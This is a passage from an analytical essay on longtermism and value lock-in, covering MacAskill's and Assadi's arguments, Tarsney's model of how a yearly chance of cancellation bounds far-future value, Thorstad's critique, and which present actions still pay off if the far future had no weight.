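- People could edit their own minds. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion forever.

Three other developments would remove the shocks that have upset such plans in the past:

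- Once people have invented nearly everything, new technology no longer overturns the existing order.
- If one country or group dominates the world, no outside rival can force it to change.
- If defence is much easier than attack, whoever first holds a star system can keep it.

Immortality alone seems unlikely to keep a ruler in power into the far future. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, because something else, such as a rebellion or war, would usually remove him. To keep power, an immortal ruler would also need loyal AI soldiers and no strong neighbours.

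A government could secure permanent power in stages, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If it is safe for 10 years, it uses that time to make itself safe for another 20, then 40, and so on. Its chance of success depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10%, the government has only a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

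A choice made now therefore only has to last until someone can make it permanent. The American founders knew nothing about computers, but the liberal values in their constitution have lasted more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and has AI enforce those values, the founders will have influenced the very long-term future.

MacAskill estimates, as a personal judgment, that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, meaning the spread of possible outcomes. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, most of the variance will remain for later generations to settle.

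### Competition could undo the choice

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. A band that kept hunting could not have stopped farming from spreading. Hunter-gatherers kept their way of life in places farmers could not reach, such as the Andaman Islands.

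Digital minds could go through something similar much faster. If employers kept copying the most productive workers, later copies might lose any trait that didn't help them compete, perhaps even consciousness. Settlers who spent resources on anything except further settlement might lose out to those who didn't. A founder's careful choice of values would then make little difference.

Assadi and MacAskill draw opposite conclusions about what happens when invention ends. MacAskill expects fewer shocks, so a ruler's plans would last longer. Assadi points out that rapid change now protects uncompetitive customs, because conditions shift before competition can eliminate them. Once technology stops changing, competition will have enough time to do so. Both effects seem real, and which is stronger depends on whether anyone has brought competition under control by then.

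According to Assadi, a world government could do that, as could strong agreements between many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that groups could safely ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier solutions have failed. If all three are 50%, the result is 12.5%. Someone who wants it below 1% has to be about 80% confident in each solution.

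Agreements depend on inspection, and even simple machines are hard to inspect. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that appeared to check nuclear warheads properly but secretly gave false results. The winning program accepted objects containing very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could have kept weapons it claimed to have dismantled. Inspecting a rival's superintelligence could be much harder, although AI inspectors might help.

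Assadi's argument doesn't rule out lasting influence, and he accepts that AGI could preserve values. His three solutions closely resemble some of MacAskill's seven routes. But the solutions are also dangerous, because a world government could become a tyranny with no freer country for comparison, and a nightwatchman on every probe would itself be a form of lock-in. Assadi also suspects that if competition drives history, deliberate efforts to stop it may achieve little.

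### What a yearly chance of cancellation does

The dispute is largely about the chance each year that something cancels the effect of a present choice. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney works out how small that chance has to be for the choice to still matter in the far future.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on vitamin A supplements with spending it to reduce the risk of human extinction over the next 1,000 years. The supplements would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. For extinction risk, he makes a deliberately low guess that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for those 1,000 years, it would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^-14.

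In his model, the survivors then spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The volume they have settled grows with the cube of time. But each year there is a chance r that something makes the earlier rescue irrelevant. Civilisation might die out anyway, or another species might arise that would have replaced us if we had died out. Leaving out constants and changes in the density of stars, the value of the rescue is proportional to

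p × ∫ t³ × e^(−rt) dt = 6p ÷ r⁴

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, t³ represents the volume settled after t years, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the effect. Because r is raised to the fourth power, making cancellation ten times less likely makes the rescue 10,000 times more valuable.

The table gives the results of the full model, scaled so that the vitamin grant is worth 1. The last column, an added calculation, gives the chance of space settlement at which the two grants are equally good.

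| Yearly chance of cancellation | Value if people settle space | Value if they stay on Earth | Chance of settlement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | No chance is enough |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 | 1 in 48 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 | None |

If people are certain to settle space, preventing extinction does more good than the vitamins as long as r is below 0.000135, or one cancellation every 7,400 years on average. If they are certain to stay on Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012, or one every 83 million years. Tarsney considers the first limit plausible but not obvious, and the second extremely demanding.

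These thresholds depend heavily on his low guess about what $1 million achieves. Suppose it instead cuts the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much value as it does today. Then the grant to prevent extinction does more good even if nobody ever reaches another star, as long as r is below 0.6% a year.

Distant galaxies matter little in the model. With r at 1 in 100,000, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years, when settlers have travelled only 100,000 light years and are still in the Milky Way. Other galaxies add much value only if effects can last far longer than a million years.

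In the model, preventing extinction is also worth more than reforming institutions, because later generations can repeal a law but can't undo extinction. If r is 1 in 100,000 for survival and 1 in 1,000 for a reform, and everything else is equal, survival is worth about 100 million times as much as the reform. MacAskill's seven routes are an answer to this, since AI enforcement could make a law nearly as hard to reverse as extinction. The lasting effect of laws passed before such enforcement exists would depend on whether they influence what the AI enforces.

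### Tiny probabilities and vast values

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney gives favourable values a small probability instead of ruling them out. He assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space if it survives, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is then a millionth or less. On these assumptions, preventing extinction now does 47 times as much good as the vitamins. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers run simulated minds on the full power of each star raises the multiple to 160 billion.

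Tarsney is uneasy about this result because the advantage of preventing extinction may depend on a chain of assumptions with a combined probability of 10^-18 or less, so the donor would almost certainly achieve nothing. One reviewer suggested that the probability of the most spectacular forms of settlement might be as low as 10^-1000, which would eliminate their influence on the result. Tarsney thinks this estimate is overconfident but admits he cannot prove it.

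Part of the problem comes from looking at one small grant at a time. A million votes often change an election, though a single vote rarely does. Tarsney cites an estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A government deciding whether to spend that much would then have more than a tiny chance of making a difference. This reply works only if the estimate is roughly right. On Tarsney's own low guess, $100 billion would cut the risk by only two in a billion.

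Thorstad, who also questioned the theorems about power-seeking AI, argues that such calculations overstate the value of preventing extinction because they ignore later dangers. Suppose every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction. If we remove a fraction f of this century's risk, the gain is only

f × v

so removing all of it is worth just one extra century, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. A higher risk makes the rescue more likely to matter, but it also means that the rescued civilisation won't last as long.

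The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. Many people who work on existential risk believe something like this, but they need to explain why the risk would fall. Settling space protects people from asteroids, but much less from hostile AI or engineered diseases. Lasting institutions that kept dangerous technology under control might lower the risk, in which case lock-in would help make survival valuable.

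### When nobody knows if an action helps

A large effect on the far future can't guide present choices if nobody knows whether it would be good or bad. Even preventing human extinction, which seems the safest case, has an uncertain effect. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and gives about a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise settle our region. Together, these estimates imply about a 75% chance that someone would replace us. If the replacements were more than a third better than we are, the far future would be better in expectation without us. The deaths of everyone alive would still be terrible.

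Other actions, such as pausing AI development or clarifying space law, are harder to judge because they could backfire.

An action with a 51% chance of raising the future's value by 1,000 and a 49% chance of lowering it by 1,000 has an expected value of +20. But someone who can say only that the chance of helping is between 45% and 60% gets an expected value between −100 and +200, so they can't tell whether to act. Tarsney avoids this difficulty by assuming exact probabilities.

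Forecasting research gives some reason for modesty about predicting the far future. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance as they looked about five years ahead, though it remained better than chance. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts for periods longer than a century.

The best reply to doubts about predicting the far future is to choose actions whose benefits people can judge without a long forecast. For example, a person can be fairly confident that keeping several options open is better than letting one reckless group choose for everyone, without predicting how anyone will use those options. But this approach rules out some plans its supporters may favor, including any detailed plan for dividing the galaxies.

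### Leaving the questions to future AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that we can leave some problems to superintelligent AI if we make it safe, since it may understand them better than we do. But the paper argues that this won't work for every problem, because some decisions will come before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to ask, and some solutions will no longer be available by the time one exists.

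The paper imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years to show how little time people might have. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thought and government timetables don't speed up. It is as if technology developed at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

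Early in such a decade, new weapons could appear, or a company or government could try to seize power with AI that is very capable but not yet wise. Voters and officials would have to decide beforehand who may control the strongest systems and who can stop them. Reforming a slow institution also takes years, however good the advice.

Bostrom and colleagues argued that agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* weighs this advantage of early deals against losing the chance to make better ones after more reflection. Promising every country some share and leaving the details until later would avoid much of that loss.

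Questions such as which experiences are most valuable, or how to divide distant galaxies, can wait much longer. Even so, *Which questions can't we punt?* argues against dropping every question that AI might answer later. A 50% chance that AI will do the work in time, and so make today's work almost worthless, roughly halves the value of doing it now. A topic that was three times as valuable as the alternative would still be about one and a half times as valuable.

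The case for waiting also assumes that the AI will give good advice and that whoever holds power will listen to it, and neither is certain.

### Present power and present harm

In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires' visions of space settlement and superintelligence are scientifically weak and help excuse the billionaires' power today. Other critics say that talk of distant galaxies draws attention away from people AI already harms, for example through surveillance or biased decisions.

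This concern has some merit. When a company describes its satellites as a step towards using all of the Sun's energy, as SpaceX did, ordinary objections about debris or monopoly can seem petty. Present people also lose out when donors choose the far future. By Tarsney's figures, about 333 people die preventable deaths for every $1 million that goes to a useless project instead of vitamin A supplements.

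Still, many proposals based on these scenarios would limit the same companies' power. They include caps on asteroid ownership, outside inspection of AI laboratories and a contract to give away extreme profits. Bad motives are a reason to look especially hard at any recommendation that would give more power to the people who make or fund it, though they don't make an argument false. For instance, MacAskill's wish for the leading country to have a comfortable lead deserves that scrutiny, even though he also wants the leader to share power.

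In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the timetable. They expect AI, like electricity, to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work and make sure systems are safe before relying on them. They also expect people to stay in control, and favour policies that make society more resilient rather than drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence.

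If those who expect slow change are right, governments have time to learn from mistakes and little reason to negotiate over the solar system now. Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research is evidence against slow progress in AI itself, but it is weaker evidence about mines, factories and governments, which could still take decades to change.

A slow timetable weakens the argument about the far future's size much less. In Tarsney's model, starting to settle space 500 years later only lowers the highest acceptable yearly chance of cancellation from 0.000135 to 0.000133. MacAskill's idea of restrictions that start only when the space economy reaches a set size is a reasonable response to disagreement about speed.

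### From scenarios to research agendas

These scenarios have influenced what some researchers study. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that this could be the most important century in history. In the post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he conceded that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed report behind it. The discussion relied partly on informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. Riedel then co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill built on that work in 2025. By January 2026, Forethought had published papers by MacAskill on world government, an international AGI project and a global convention on the intelligence explosion.

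A question about the next trillion years had thus led to proposals for institutions in the next decade. So few people work on such questions that a few writers can redirect much of the field. This makes it easy to correct the neglect of a topic, but also easy for everyone to make the same mistake.

It is harder to tell how much funding these scenarios have motivated. Longview's 2025 call for research on AI sentience fits the concern about trillions of future digital minds, but a donor who cared only about today's systems could have made the same call. Open Philanthropy employed Riedel while he wrote his notes, so it paid for some early thinking, but this doesn't show that concern about lock-in determined its grants.

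Forethought says the case for improving the long-term future "stands or falls" with the actions people can take. One useful test is whether an action would still be worth doing if the far future had no weight. If $100 billion can cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, then $1 million cuts it by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800 lives in expectation if the danger falls within their lifetimes, more than twice as many as the vitamins would. On Tarsney's low guess, the same $1 million saves about 0.00016 of a life. For this choice, better evidence about what safety work achieves would be more useful than a better estimate of the number of galaxies.

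Securing AI systems against theft and testing them for dangerous behaviour also pass this test, because they can prevent harm within a few years. Drafting rules for probes to other galaxies fails it. Space property law is in between because it already affects a few mining companies, but most of its supposed importance lies in the future, so it justifies paying for some legal work but little else.

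For work that fails this test, a funder can ask how long the effect needs to last. A rule on who owns asteroids only has to last until large-scale mining begins, when the first owners may become impossible to dislodge. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted since 1967, so a rule could plausibly survive until then, although countries remain free to leave the treaty.
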